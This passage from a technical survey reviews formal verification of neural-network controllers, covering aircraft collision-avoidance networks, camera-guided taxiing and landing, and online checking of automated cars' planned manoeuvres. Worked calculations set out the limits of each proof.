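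Julian and Kochenderfer included sensor error only for HorizontalCAS, by enlarging each cell by 5 percent of its distance from the aircraft before running the verifier. This allows an error of 2,500 ft at 50,000 ft and 100 ft at 2,000 ft. The verifier took about a hundred times as long and did not prove the system safe. In many cells the network could now advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory, so the calculation included runs in which it kept reversing until the aircraft nearly collided. The paper's introduction implies that the system was safe with sensor error, but its results do not show whether it was. They suggest penalising reversals more heavily, as they did for pilot delay, but do not report a proof with that change.

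### Working backward from near-collisions

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the 45-network prototype over its whole range of speeds. The prototype's inputs are the distance to the intruder, the bearing θ, the intruder's relative heading ψ, both speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory. Every second it outputs an advisory, which is either a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right, or a report that there is no conflict.

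Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. These assumptions favour the system, so a controller that fails under them has a fault that better sensors cannot correct.

A network has no inverse to run backward, so Bak and Tran rounded its inputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number to try. Their software starts with about 1.27 million small sets that together cover every near-collision. For each set, it computes where the aircraft were one second earlier under a given advisory. It then runs the network on every rounded state in that region, keeps those that produce that advisory, and repeats the step. If a chain of states leads back beyond a separation of 60,760 ft, where the system becomes active, an ordinary encounter can end in a near-collision.

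Rounding alone could cause such a failure, so they replayed each one on the original networks. They usually found a real near-collision within a minute.

| Aircraft speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the advisories turned it back in |
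| 964 | 1,198 | The advisories kept the aircraft turning right until the two were 498.5 ft apart |
| 111 | 390 | The advice changed from weak left to strong right when the bearing jumped from −180° to 180° |

The 964 ft/s case fails by only 1.5 ft. The 114 ft/s case is much more serious because the system caused the near-collision. Bak and Tran point out that the usual safety measure can miss such cases because it compares the total number of near-collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents many near-collisions and causes a few would still score well.

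Random testing rarely finds these failures. Among 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, an average of 17 ended in a near-collision. When the altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07. After 150 million simulations, the fastest aircraft in any equal-altitude failure found by random testing was flying at 452 ft/s, but the backward search found a failure at 882 ft/s.

Bak and Tran also proved, in 32 minutes, that the rounded system is safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. Airliners cruise more slowly than that, so the proof covers few aircraft that would use the system. The proof also checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds could close by up to 2,400 ft between checks and pass through the whole 1,000 ft danger zone.

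The rounding changes each coordinate of the relative position by up to 125 ft. The proof does not cover sensor errors of that size, because a sensor error could take any value within its bound, while rounding always changes a given state in the same way.

### A proof without a time limit

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves safety without propagating sets. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Earlier researchers had used it to prove that an aircraft stays safe forever if each advisory comes from the set permitted in the current state. Teuber and colleagues therefore only have to show that the network never chooses a forbidden advisory in any state the earlier proof covers. Like the Reluplex checks, this check examines single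 outputs, but the property it tests is derived from the aircraft's motion, so satisfying it proves the whole encounter safe.

The permitted sets have curved boundaries, but most network verifiers accept only straight ones. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) approximated the curves with straight lines and found thousands of unsafe advisories. Teuber and colleagues also start with straight lines, but they check each apparent failure against the exact boundary. This check was necessary in one of their proofs because the approximation alone had produced false alarms.

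One analysis covered eight VerticalCAS networks, each with 270 units, for intruders in level flight. The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were proved safe, in about 20 minutes each. The six used after stronger advisories were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of failures. In one example, the network reversed an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more to a descent, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, even the two networks that were safe in level flight had failures.

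These results are compatible with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS is safe. The two studies used different networks, and Julian and Kochenderfer considered only states that an encounter could reach from its start. Teuber and colleagues considered every state from which safety was still possible, including some that the network's earlier advice might never lead to. Their test is therefore stricter, and it would also cover an aircraft put in such a state by an unexpected event. But they ignored the "clear of conflict" advisory, so their proofs do not cover cases where the network wrongly gives no alert, and they assumed perfect sensors.

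### VerticalCAS in the 2026 competition

In the ARCH competition, VerticalCAS starts with the intruder 129 to 133 ft below an aircraft that is descending towards it. The two must stay more than 100 ft apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. After an advisory such as "do not descend", the pilot may pull up with an acceleration of g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is gravitational acceleration. To simplify the problem, the tools had the pilot follow one rule for the whole run, either always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the worst, which brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

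CORA and CROWN-Reach tested both rules, and JuliaReach tested only the middle one. Their results matched on every verdict that Sasaki and colleagues list. The last three columns of the following table are hand calculations from the benchmark's equations. They assume that the intruder is 129 ft below the aircraft and that the pilot pulls up from the first second.

| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middle rule | Worst rule | Closest with 7g/24 (ft) | Closest with g/4 (ft) | Closest with g/3 (ft) |
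|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified | 108.8 | 106.1 | 111.5 |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified | 102.8 | 97.7 | 105.5 |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified | 94.8 | 88.7 | 99.5 |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified | 85.8 | 79.4 | 91.8 |

The hand calculation reproduces every verdict. At the two fastest descents, even the hardest pull-up leaves less than 100 ft of separation, so no advisory could have passed the test. Those "falsified" verdicts result from the choice of starting states and are not evidence of a fault in the networks.

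The verdicts also have a narrower meaning than the benchmark's name suggests. The run starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and ends 15 seconds before, so a falsified run is not yet a near-collision. And a pilot who chooses among three accelerations every second has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences over ten seconds, of which the tools tested at most two for each starting state. The worst choice in one second is not necessarily the worst over ten, since a different choice could lead the network to give worse advice later. (The competition report gives the advisories' climb rates in feet per second, but it means feet per minute, as 1,500 ft/s is faster than sound. The initial descents really are in feet per second.)

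### The least noise that causes a failure

In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest measurement error that makes a system fail, instead of fixing an error bound and checking whether the system is safe.

Measurement error affects the aircraft's motion only through the controller's command. If the controller has only a few possible actions and there is no disturbance, the sequence of actions determines the run. The method can therefore search a tree in which each branch is an action, instead of trying the infinitely many possible errors.

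For each branch, the software finds the smallest error that would make the network choose that action. It uses binary search, with a network verifier checking whether any error up to a given size is enough, until the result is accurate to within 0.01 percent of the sensor's range. The noise needed for a whole path is the largest of these errors along its branches. The software always extends the path that needs the least noise so far.

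For example, suppose an aircraft can turn left (L) or right (R) on each of two steps. Without noise, the network outputs L both times, which is safe.

| Path | Noise for step 1 | Noise for step 2 | Noise for the path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | 0 | 0 | 0 | safe |
| R, L | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | safe |
| R, R | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | near-collision |
| L, R | 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% | near-collision |

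The software reaches the paths in the order shown and stops at R, R, which must be the failure that needs the least noise. If another failing path needed less than 0.6 percent, every branch on it would too, so the software would have followed it to the end earlier. If the analyst stops the search before it finds a failure, the noise level reached so far is still a proven safe limit for that starting state and run length.

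For ACAS Xu, Krish and colleagues sampled near-collisions on a circle of 500 ft around the intruder and searched backward from each until the network reported no conflict twice in a row. They modeled errors in the distance, the bearing θ and the relative heading ψ. The smallest noise that led to a near-collision was 0.63 percent of each sensor's range, or about 2.3 degrees in each angle. When only θ was wrong, it took an error of 4.96 degrees, or 1.38 percent of the range. The controller tolerated much larger errors in the distance or relative heading alone, so an engineer with a limited budget should improve the bearing measurement first. Katz and colleagues describe the bearing as difficult to estimate.

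A single bad reading was never enough to make ACAS Xu fail. Most failures needed noise at more than three-quarters of the steps, and the largest errors tended to come near the end. As with the lane-keeping car, persistent errors are more likely than independent ones to produce such a sequence, although they would still have to be in the harmful direction each time.

In a second aviation test, a network steered an aircraft back into formation behind a leader. Across 16 sampled starting points, the smallest noise that caused a collision was 7.1 percent of the input ranges, or less than 100 ft in position. This percentage is higher than the one for ACAS Xu, but the two refer to different input ranges and tasks.

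Krish and colleagues also compared their search with three published attack methods on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The smallest noise that could cause a failure was 1.6 percent. The best attack needed 1.65 percent, and the other two needed 13.2 and 14.7 percent. An engineer who relied on either of those two would have overestimated the safe noise level by a factor of eight or nine.

The guarantee applies to one starting state, or to one final state if the search runs backward. To compare such states, Krish and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results to choose the next state to try. This method can miss the most vulnerable state. For ACAS Xu, it usually found a case that failed at 0.65 percent noise and missed the one that failed at 0.63 percent. Krish and colleagues also held the speeds fixed and excluded encounters that would have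 failed without noise. Bak and Tran found near-collisions without noise at other speeds, so 0.63 percent is not a safe limit for the whole system.

The method also needs a small number of actions. The formation controller originally chose its rudder and throttle settings from a continuous range, so Krish and colleagues trained a version with four settings for each. When they applied the harmful errors to the original controller, the aircraft came close to the collision distance but never reached it. Wind or a manoeuvring intruder would be harder to include, because the sequence of actions would no longer determine the run and each point in the tree would have to hold a set of states.

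## Camera-guided taxiing and landing

A collision-avoidance network takes a handful of numbers, so an analyst can describe its possible inputs by giving a range for each. A controller that steers by camera takes an image, and no formula describes the set of images a real camera could produce from a given position. Researchers have either modelled the camera in a form that a verifier can analyse, or ignored the images and bounded the perception error. They have tried both approaches on the same taxiing aircraft.

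Ranges of pixel values describe the set of images badly. Suppose a white centreline falls in the fifth column of one image and the sixth of another. The smallest ranges that include both images allow every shade of grey in both columns, so they also include images with no line. Narrow ranges around a single photograph avoid this problem, but they leave out skid marks, shadows and anything else that changes many pixels at once. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a rule covering "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Such a rule is hard to state mathematically because the image also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road.

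### The taxiing aircraft

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the X-Plane flight simulator, with a camera on its right wing. It taxis at 5 m/s along a runway at Grant County International Airport and fails if it goes more than 10 m from the centreline. Two numbers describe its state: the crosstrack position p (its distance to one side of the centreline) and the heading error θ. A neural network estimates both from the camera image, and a proportional rule turns the estimates into a steering angle:

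φ = −0.74 (estimate of p) − 0.44 (estimate of θ)

The front and rear wheels are 5 m apart, so at 5 m/s the motion is

rate of change of p = 5 sin θ

rate of change of θ = tan φ.

Papers give the first gain of the same steering rule as either 0.74 or 0.013, depending on whether they use degrees or radians. Chakraborty and Bansal measure the heading in degrees and use 0.74, while Lin and colleagues take the controller from them and use radians. A gain of 0.74 degrees per metre is 0.74 × π/180 = 0.0129 radians per metre, which rounds to 0.013. The other gain is 0.44 in both units because it converts one angle into another. The size of the steering angle also confirms that 0.74 is in degrees per metre, since an aircraft 10 m from the centreline and parallel to it steers by 7.4 degrees, and 7.4 radians would be more than a full turn.

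Chakraborty and Bansal's perception network reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Most of the proofs below concern a much smaller network that reads greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, and a proof about one network does not apply to the other.

### A generative network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a neural network that produces an image for any given state. They first rendered 10,000 images along a 200-metre stretch of the runway, with states spread evenly across crosstrack positions up to 11 m and heading errors up to 30 degrees. They cropped each image, converted it to greyscale and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels.

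They used these images to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. Besides the state, the generator takes two latent inputs, numbers with no fixed meaning that let it produce different images for the same state. These inputs were meant to account for the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether the camera sees a centreline dash or a gap. Because the original generator was hard to verify, Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network with four layers of 256 ReLU units to reproduce its images.

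The generator's output has the same form as the perception network's input, so an analyst can join the two into one network. The combined network takes only four numbers (the two state variables and the two latent inputs), and the analyst can give a range for each.

The rest of the calculation resembles Julian and Kochenderfer's cell method for collision avoidance. Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each spanning about 17 cm of position and half a degree of heading. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all allowed latent inputs.

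The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. For starting states on the runway, the analysis was inconclusive only when the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outward, where it probably has no time to turn back.

In a second test, the aircraft started up to 10 m from the centreline with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. The reachable set shrank to a small region around the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays in that region from then on. This convergence is about as fast as the steering rule allows, since even with perfect perception and small angles, an aircraft that starts 10 m out and parallel to the centreline is still about 0.3 m away after 16 seconds. The test does not show that the aircraft stays on the runway throughout, because some starting states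 are at the runway's edge and point outward.

### Which images the proof covers

These proofs cover exactly the images the generator can produce from the allowed inputs. Katz and colleagues introduced a recall measure to check how well the generated images represent the rendered ones. For each training image, a verifier finds the closest image the generator can produce for the same state. The distance between the two is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Recall is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance r of a generated image.

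The measure detected one bad version of the generator, which produced only images of the gaps between centreline dashes and had clearly lower recall. For the chosen generator, the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

But high recall does not extend the proof to real images. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel has changed from black to white or that all 128 pixels have changed by about 0.09, and the distance does not measure how much either change would affect the steering. To cover real images, the verifier would have to include every image within r of a generated one, which Katz and colleagues leave to future work. They also calculated recall on the training images, so it gives no direct evidence about the rest of the runway.

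The range of latent inputs also affects what the proof covers. The generator was trained with both latent inputs between −1 and 1, but inputs near the ends of this range often produced images with visible flaws. Katz and colleagues therefore limited both to between −0.8 and 0.8 for the proof, which excludes 36 percent of the possible pairs. This decision is reasonable, since they report that it did not significantly reduce recall, but the proof no longer covers the excluded images. If any of them resembled a real view that the network misreads, the analysis would miss that error.

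Cai and colleagues also studied an emergency-braking system, where they trimmed much further, limiting each of the generator's four latent inputs to between −0.01 and 0.01. They describe these inputs as following a standard normal distribution. Only about four in a billion random draws would fall within all four limits, so the proof covers a tiny part of what this generator can produce.

### Composition and unrolling

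The cell method gives loose results for two reasons. It bounds the steering separately from the state, which ignores how the two are related, as separate intervals did for the lane-keeping car. It also rounds the reachable set outward to whole cells after every step.

Cai and colleagues reduce the first error by composition, analysing the generator, perception network, steering rule and aircraft motion together. They first added the motion to the network as an extra layer and used a CROWN-based verifier. This failed because the early bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they included 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They then succeeded by using exact star sets for the networks and a linear approximation with an error bound for the motion.

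To reduce the second error, they unrolled the loop, analysing two control periods as one large calculation and rounding to cells only at the end. The table compares the regions in which the aircraft eventually stays.

| Method | Cells in the final region | Time until the set stops changing (s) | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cell method | 661 | 22 | – |
| Composition, one period | 383 | 22 | 51 |
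| Composition, two periods | 240 | 26 | 3,955 |

The original method's final region is 175 percent larger than the one from two-period unrolling. (The original method's time of 22 seconds differs from Katz and colleagues' 16, probably because the implementations differ.) Analysing two periods together took 77 times as much computing as analysing one, so unrolling much further is impractical.

All three methods prove convergence in this test, but in harder tests the extra precision can determine whether the proof succeeds. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells and started the aircraft within 9 m of the centreline, only two-period unrolling proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less well-trained perception network, both new methods succeeded and the original failed.

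### Why faster control is harder to verify

An aircraft that updates its steering more often should be easier to keep on the runway, but the cell method proves less about it. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured how much of the taxiing system's state space they could verify at different update rates:

| Steering updates per second | Share of the state space verified |
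|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous, with their new method | 84% |

The loss comes from rounding to whole cells. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft moves sideways by less than 1 cm in one 0.01-second step. But if it could be near the side of its cell, the software has to mark the next cell as reachable, and each cell is 17 cm wide. At 100 steps a second, the computed set can spread sideways at 17 m/s, although the aircraft is travelling at only 5 m/s.

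To analyse continuous steering, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the networks in each cell with a linear formula plus an error bound. An ordinary reachability tool can then follow the motion without stopping at every update. The 84 percent result is sound only if the networks' output stays within the error bound in every cell. The team tried to prove this with two leading verifiers, but for about 80 percent of the cells the tools neither proved nor disproved it, even with time limits of up to 12 hours. In a few of the other cells, the true error was about 5 percent larger than the bound. Widening all the bounds by 10 percent reduced the verified share only to 83 percent, which suggests that the result is robust, though it remains unproven.

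### A geometric camera for landing

For a simple scene, geometry can determine the image exactly. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) analysed a landing aircraft whose camera sees only the two edge lines of a runway 40 m wide and 3,000 m long. It used a pinhole camera model, in which light travels in straight lines through a single point, and black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels.

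Their method turns this camera into a ReLU network with weights calculated by hand. Perspective requires dividing by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly, so the method describes the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway line appear in the image. A pixel is switched on if the line between those points crosses one of the pixel's four sides. ReLUs can handle this test because it needs only sums, multiplication by fixed numbers, and sign comparisons. It takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for the whole image.

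Joining this network to the controller gives a single network that maps states to commands, as with the generator, but without latent inputs or training images. The software then divides the states into small regions and finds how much the command can vary within each region before the aircraft might break the safety rule. A verifier checks that the controller stays within that limit.

In the test, the aircraft flew straight towards the runway at 25 m/s, and the controller adjusted only its pitch. The safety rule was to avoid one dangerous combination of position, altitude and pitch, and the search looked 2 seconds ahead, in 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The controller passed, and verification took an average of 76 seconds per region. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report times for a random sample of 100 of the 4,096 regions and for the first 500. The test shows that the method works, but it does not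 prove that the aircraft lands safely, because it checked only one hazard over 2 seconds.

The geometric model is exact only for an ideal camera and a runway made of two lines. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that the model cannot include image noise, and they leave wind and uncertainty about the camera to future work.

### World models

In this research, a world model is a network that learns to generate the image for each state. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) train one without latent inputs, so it generates exactly one image per state. They argue that latent inputs have no physical meaning and force the verifier to cover images that the camera would never produce. In training, they give more weight to the pixels that affect the controller and penalise any difference between the controller's commands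 for the real and generated images.

The tests of the method covered a braking car and three standard control problems, but not an aircraft. From the same starting sets, the computed range of the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. The commands were also 1.6 to 16.9 times closer to those for real images.

Some of that narrowing comes from covering fewer images. With one image per state, the proof assumes that the view changes only when the vehicle moves, so it does not cover changes such as a passing cloud. Geng and colleagues say that their proofs hold only for the system with the world model in place of the camera, and that the model may perform poorly under large changes in lighting. Even without latent inputs, the vision networks caused 67 to 78 percent of the over-approximation on average.

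Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, restore the variation but make each latent input stand for a measurable condition, such as the lighting, with a stated range. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the latent inputs change only its brightness and contrast within each layer. A proof over the whole range therefore covers a well-defined set of conditions, assuming the model renders them accurately. The analysis is pessimistic because the verifier also lets the conditions change freely from one image to the next, while real daylight changes more gradually.

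Their smallest model, with 50,000 parameters, was more accurate on taxiing images not used for training than the 232,000-parameter generator that Katz and colleagues had verified. They did not repeat the taxiing proof because others had already verified that system. Their appendix gives the heading in radians with a gain of 0.74, which is probably a units error.

Akinwande and colleagues ran their verification method on the braking benchmark instead, where a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells undecided in the greyscale version. With the same GAN, Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell, verifying 6,536 and finding failures in 3,464. For more than half of the verified cells, completing the proof required a backward calculation from the failure set. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

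For the colour version, the researchers used their own world model and decided over 80 percent of the cells in 550 hours. They had to replace the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. A network of the original type misjudged the distance by 0.17 m on average, compared with 0.38 m for the replacement. But in about 10 hours, the verifier proved only 10 cells safe with the original type, compared with 120 with the replacement. An engineer may have to choose between a more accurate perception network and one that is easier to verify.

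### Bounding the error instead of the image

Lin and colleagues' Hamilton–Jacobi tool, RoVer-CoRe, needs only bounds on the errors in crosstrack position and heading, not a model of the images. They set these bounds to cover a given share of the network's errors on a test set of X-Plane images. The aircraft started on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and had to stay on the runway for 20 seconds.

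The original gains are safe up to a coverage of 0.9968 but not at 0.997, though some other gains are still safe at that level. The two levels differ by only 2 images in 10,000, so whether the original gains are found safe depends on a few of the largest errors.

The steering rule shows how large those errors have to be. Suppose the network always misjudges the crosstrack position by v₁ metres and the heading by v₂ degrees. The aircraft settles parallel to the centreline where the steering angle is zero:

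0.74 (p + v₁) + 0.44 v₂ = 0, so p = −(v₁ + 0.59 v₂).

For small angles, a constant error also does the most harm over 20 seconds. The aircraft therefore leaves the runway once v₁ + 0.59 v₂ reaches about 10 m, for example with errors of 6 m and 7 degrees in the same direction. The bounds at a coverage of 0.997 must be roughly this large, so the network is badly wrong on a few images in every thousand.

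The formula also helps explain the two unsafe controllers that Lin and colleagues examined. A larger heading gain increases the factor 0.59, so the same heading error makes the aircraft drift further from the centreline. A larger crosstrack gain reduces that factor but causes the over-correction described earlier.

### Coverage of images and coverage of runs

A coverage of 0.9968 refers to single images, while safety depends on whole runs. If the aircraft takes one image per second, a 20-second run has 20 images. If their errors are independent and each has a 0.9968 chance of staying within the bounds, the chance that all 20 do is

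0.9968²⁰ = 0.938.

About 6 percent of runs would then include an error that the proof does not cover. At 20 images per second, a run has 400 images, and the chance that all of them stay within the bounds falls to 28 percent. If the 0.9968 probability applies separately to the crosstrack and heading errors, an image could break at least one of the two bounds up to 0.64 percent of the time, and the chance that every image in a 20-image run stays within both could be as low as 88 percent.

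A single bad image affects the steering only until the next image arrives. But errors in successive images are related, so uncovered errors would occur in fewer runs than if they were independent, and would last longer in those runs. Such persistent errors are the most dangerous case for this aircraft.

The errors also depend on where the aircraft is. Chakraborty and Bansal computed the taxiing system's unsafe states from simulator images at about a million grid points and compared them with the unsafe states under perfect perception. Most of the additional unsafe states were near the runway's edges. When the aircraft is close to an edge and points outward, little of the runway is in the camera's view and the network's estimates become poor. A single error bound for the whole runway is therefore too pessimistic near the centreline, and errors near the edges may exceed it far more often than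 0.32 percent of the time.

An engineer could instead use the conformal method described earlier to calibrate a separate bound for each part of the runway from whole runs. Geng and colleagues, who developed that regional method, object that earlier Hamilton–Jacobi work on cameras used a hand-chosen noise bound, which rules out a formal guarantee. Lin and colleagues improve on this by deriving their bounds from test errors, but their coverage figure is still not the probability that a run is safe.

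### When the light, weather or runway changes

The taxiing and landing studies used simulated images or a formula for an ideal camera, so conditions at the real airport differ from those studied even on a sunny day. The next step for an engineer would depend on the approach.

| Approach | New lighting or weather | New runway |
|---|---|---|
| Generative network | Collect images, retrain the generator and repeat the proof | The same |
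| Geometric camera | No way to include it; the model assumes that both edge lines are always visible | Change the dimensions in the formula and repeat the proof |
| World model without latent inputs | Train a separate model for each condition and repeat the proof | Retrain and repeat the proof |
| World model with physical latent inputs | Already covered if it lies within the stated ranges and the model renders it accurately | Retrain and repeat the proof |
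| Bound on perception error | Measure the new errors; the proof still applies if they stay within the bound | The same, but repeat the proof if the runway is narrower |

The error bound is the easiest to check in new conditions. An engineer can drive the aircraft in fog, record its true position with another sensor, and compare the camera network's errors with the bound. With a generative network, the engineer would have to show that the generator can produce every foggy image that matters, and no accepted test for that exists. The engineer could use recall to show that the recorded images are close to generated ones, but a small difference in pixels might still change the steering a lot.

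The disadvantage of an error bound is that it does not show which images cause large errors. If errors on foggy images exceed the bound, the engineer has to widen it, but the taxiing controller with its original gains can tolerate almost no increase. The remaining options are to change the gains, improve the perception network or keep the aircraft parked when it is foggy.

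## Checking an automated car while it drives

Engineers can analyse a taxiing aircraft's controller before the aircraft moves because it uses one runway, but a car meets a new arrangement of road users at every moment. If five road users are nearby and an engineer describes each by four numbers (position and speed, along and across the road), with only ten possible values per number, there are 10²⁰ possible situations on a single stretch of road. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, point out that there would be too many situations to verify even after grouping similar ones. Heß, Althoff and Sattel add that no finite list could cover every situation, because movements vary continuously and the surroundings are partly unknown.

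The alternative is online verification, in which onboard software checks each planned manoeuvre shortly before the car carries it out. The proof only has to cover the current situation and the next few seconds, but the software must finish it before the manoeuvre starts.

### One cycle of the check

The software repeats the same steps throughout the drive:

1. It reads the sensors and uses the error bounds to turn each reading into a range.
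2. For every road user it has detected, it computes the area that road user could occupy during each short interval of the next few seconds. This is called occupancy prediction.
3. It computes the area the car itself could occupy while trying to follow its plan, given sensor errors and disturbances.
4. It compares these areas interval by interval. The plan passes if they never overlap, the car stays on the road, and the plan ends with a stop in a safe place.
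5. If the plan passes, the car switches to it. If not, the car stays on its previous plan, which includes a stop that the software has already verified.

Because of the last step, the car's safety never depends on the next check succeeding.

A braking example shows why the ranges matter. A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry, needs 0.5 s to react and can brake at 8 m/s². It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before it brakes and 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m while braking, so it needs 35 m to stop. If its sensors measure a gap of 38 m, it appears to have 3 m to spare.

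Now suppose that the speed could be 20.5 m/s, the brakes might manage only 7 m/s², and the gap could be 1 m shorter than measured. The car then needs

20.5 × 0.5 + 20.5²/(2 × 7) = 10.25 + 30.02 = 40.3 m,

but has only 37 m. It hits the lorry at about 6.8 m/s, or 24 km/h. The weaker brakes contribute most. On their own they add 3.6 m to the stopping distance, which is already enough to cause a collision, while the higher speed adds 1.5 m.

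To be sure of stopping, the car has to start reacting while the measured gap is still at least 41.3 m. Suppose the software checks a new plan every half second. At a reading of 60 m, the true gap is at least 59 m. Driving on for half a second shortens it by at most 10.25 m, leaving at least 48.75 m, so the plan passes. If the next reading is 50 m, driving on could leave only 38.75 m, so the software rejects the plan and the car begins the stop that the software verified half a second earlier.

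Faster checks let the car brake later. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff want verification to be fast enough for planners that produce a new plan at least 20 times a second. At that rate, the car in the example could drive on until the reading fell to about 42.3 m.

Time spent on perception has the same effect. A larger neural network that halved the gap error to 0.5 m but took 0.1 s longer would add half a metre of margin but lose two metres to the delay. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, describe how to use reachable sets to choose network sizes when several perception networks share one graphics processor. They increase the error bound of one state variable at a time and measure how much this enlarges the reachable set or reduces the safety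 margin. The variables with the greatest effect get the larger networks. In a simulated small racing car, these were the car's lateral position and the width of the track. With networks sized this way, the car strayed less from its intended path than with poorly chosen sizes, even when the networks used less of the processor in total.

### Where the car itself could be

In an earlier paper, *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Althoff and Dolan point out that a plan can be safe if the car follows it perfectly but unsafe if the car deviates from it. The simplest remedy is a fixed margin around the planned path, but the margin would have to be more than a metre wide to cover a hard swerve, and the car could then never drive slowly through a narrow gap between parked cars.

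In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) therefore computed the possible deviation for each manoeuvre. Their vehicle model has seven state variables, including the speed, the heading and the angle of the front wheels. Sensor noise enters through the controller that follows the path, and disturbances such as potholes act on the motion directly. The software uses the zonotope method for nonlinear motion described earlier. If its estimate of the linearisation error proves too small, it rejects the plan instead of trying again, because repeated attempts would make the computing time unpredictable.

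Althoff and Dolan tested the method on a Cadillac SRX at a former steelworks in Pittsburgh. The car changed lanes and returned at 7.5 m/s, 14 times on loose tarmac with potholes and 13 times on a better surface. The measurement error bounds were 6 cm for each position coordinate, 0.15 degrees for heading and 0.06 m/s for speed. The position and heading bounds are three standard deviations of the manufacturer's stated noise, so an occasional reading will exceed them. The disturbance bounds are less certain because Althoff and Dolan left validating them in extensive test drives to future work.

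The calculation took 4.2 seconds on a laptop for a 7.5-second manoeuvre, but the car can switch to a new plan only once the check is complete, and by then it has driven another 31.5 m. Althoff and Dolan estimated that if a child stepped into the street, the check would have to finish within about 0.1 seconds. They proposed storing verified emergency manoeuvres in advance. Similarly, Heß and colleagues developed a method that computes reachable sets beforehand for short pieces of manoeuvre, which the car can later join together.

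### Where other road users could be

The uncertainty about other road users is much larger, because no sensor can measure what a driver is about to do. If a vehicle can accelerate at up to a in any direction, after t seconds its centre lies within a circle of radius ½at² around the point it would have reached at constant velocity. At the tyre-grip limit of about 10 m/s², the radius is 5 m after one second, 20 m after two and 45 m after three.

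One objection to this approach is that it can rule out normal driving. An oncoming car in the next lane, 3.5 m to the side, could reach the automated car's lane in 0.84 seconds. If the software allowed for that, it could hardly ever verify a plan to pass oncoming traffic, and the car could not use an ordinary two-way road. Pedestrians cause the same problem. With the delay and the weaker brakes from the example above, a car 2 m short of a pedestrian who might step out at any moment could travel at no more than 2.8 m/s, or 10 km/h. Pek and Althoff acknowledge that worst-case regions can grow so quickly that the software often rejects the car's plans and leaves it without a safe one.

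Part of the answer is to assume that other road users obey stated traffic rules. Besides the limits of tyres and engines, Althoff and Dolan assume that other vehicles

- stay below a maximum speed, which can be set somewhat above the legal limit,
- do not drive backwards in their lane, and
- do not leave the road or enter lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

They may still brake, accelerate or change to another lane in the same direction at any time.

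To avoid a full reachability analysis for each vehicle, the software computes one set of positions from the motion along the lane and another from the sideways motion, then keeps only their overlap. Each set contains every position the vehicle could reach, so the overlap does too. The motion along the lane needs only two runs. The front limit comes from starting at the furthest forward position and highest speed and accelerating fully, and the rear limit comes from starting at the rearmost position and lowest speed and braking fully. This takes a few hundredths of a second in total.

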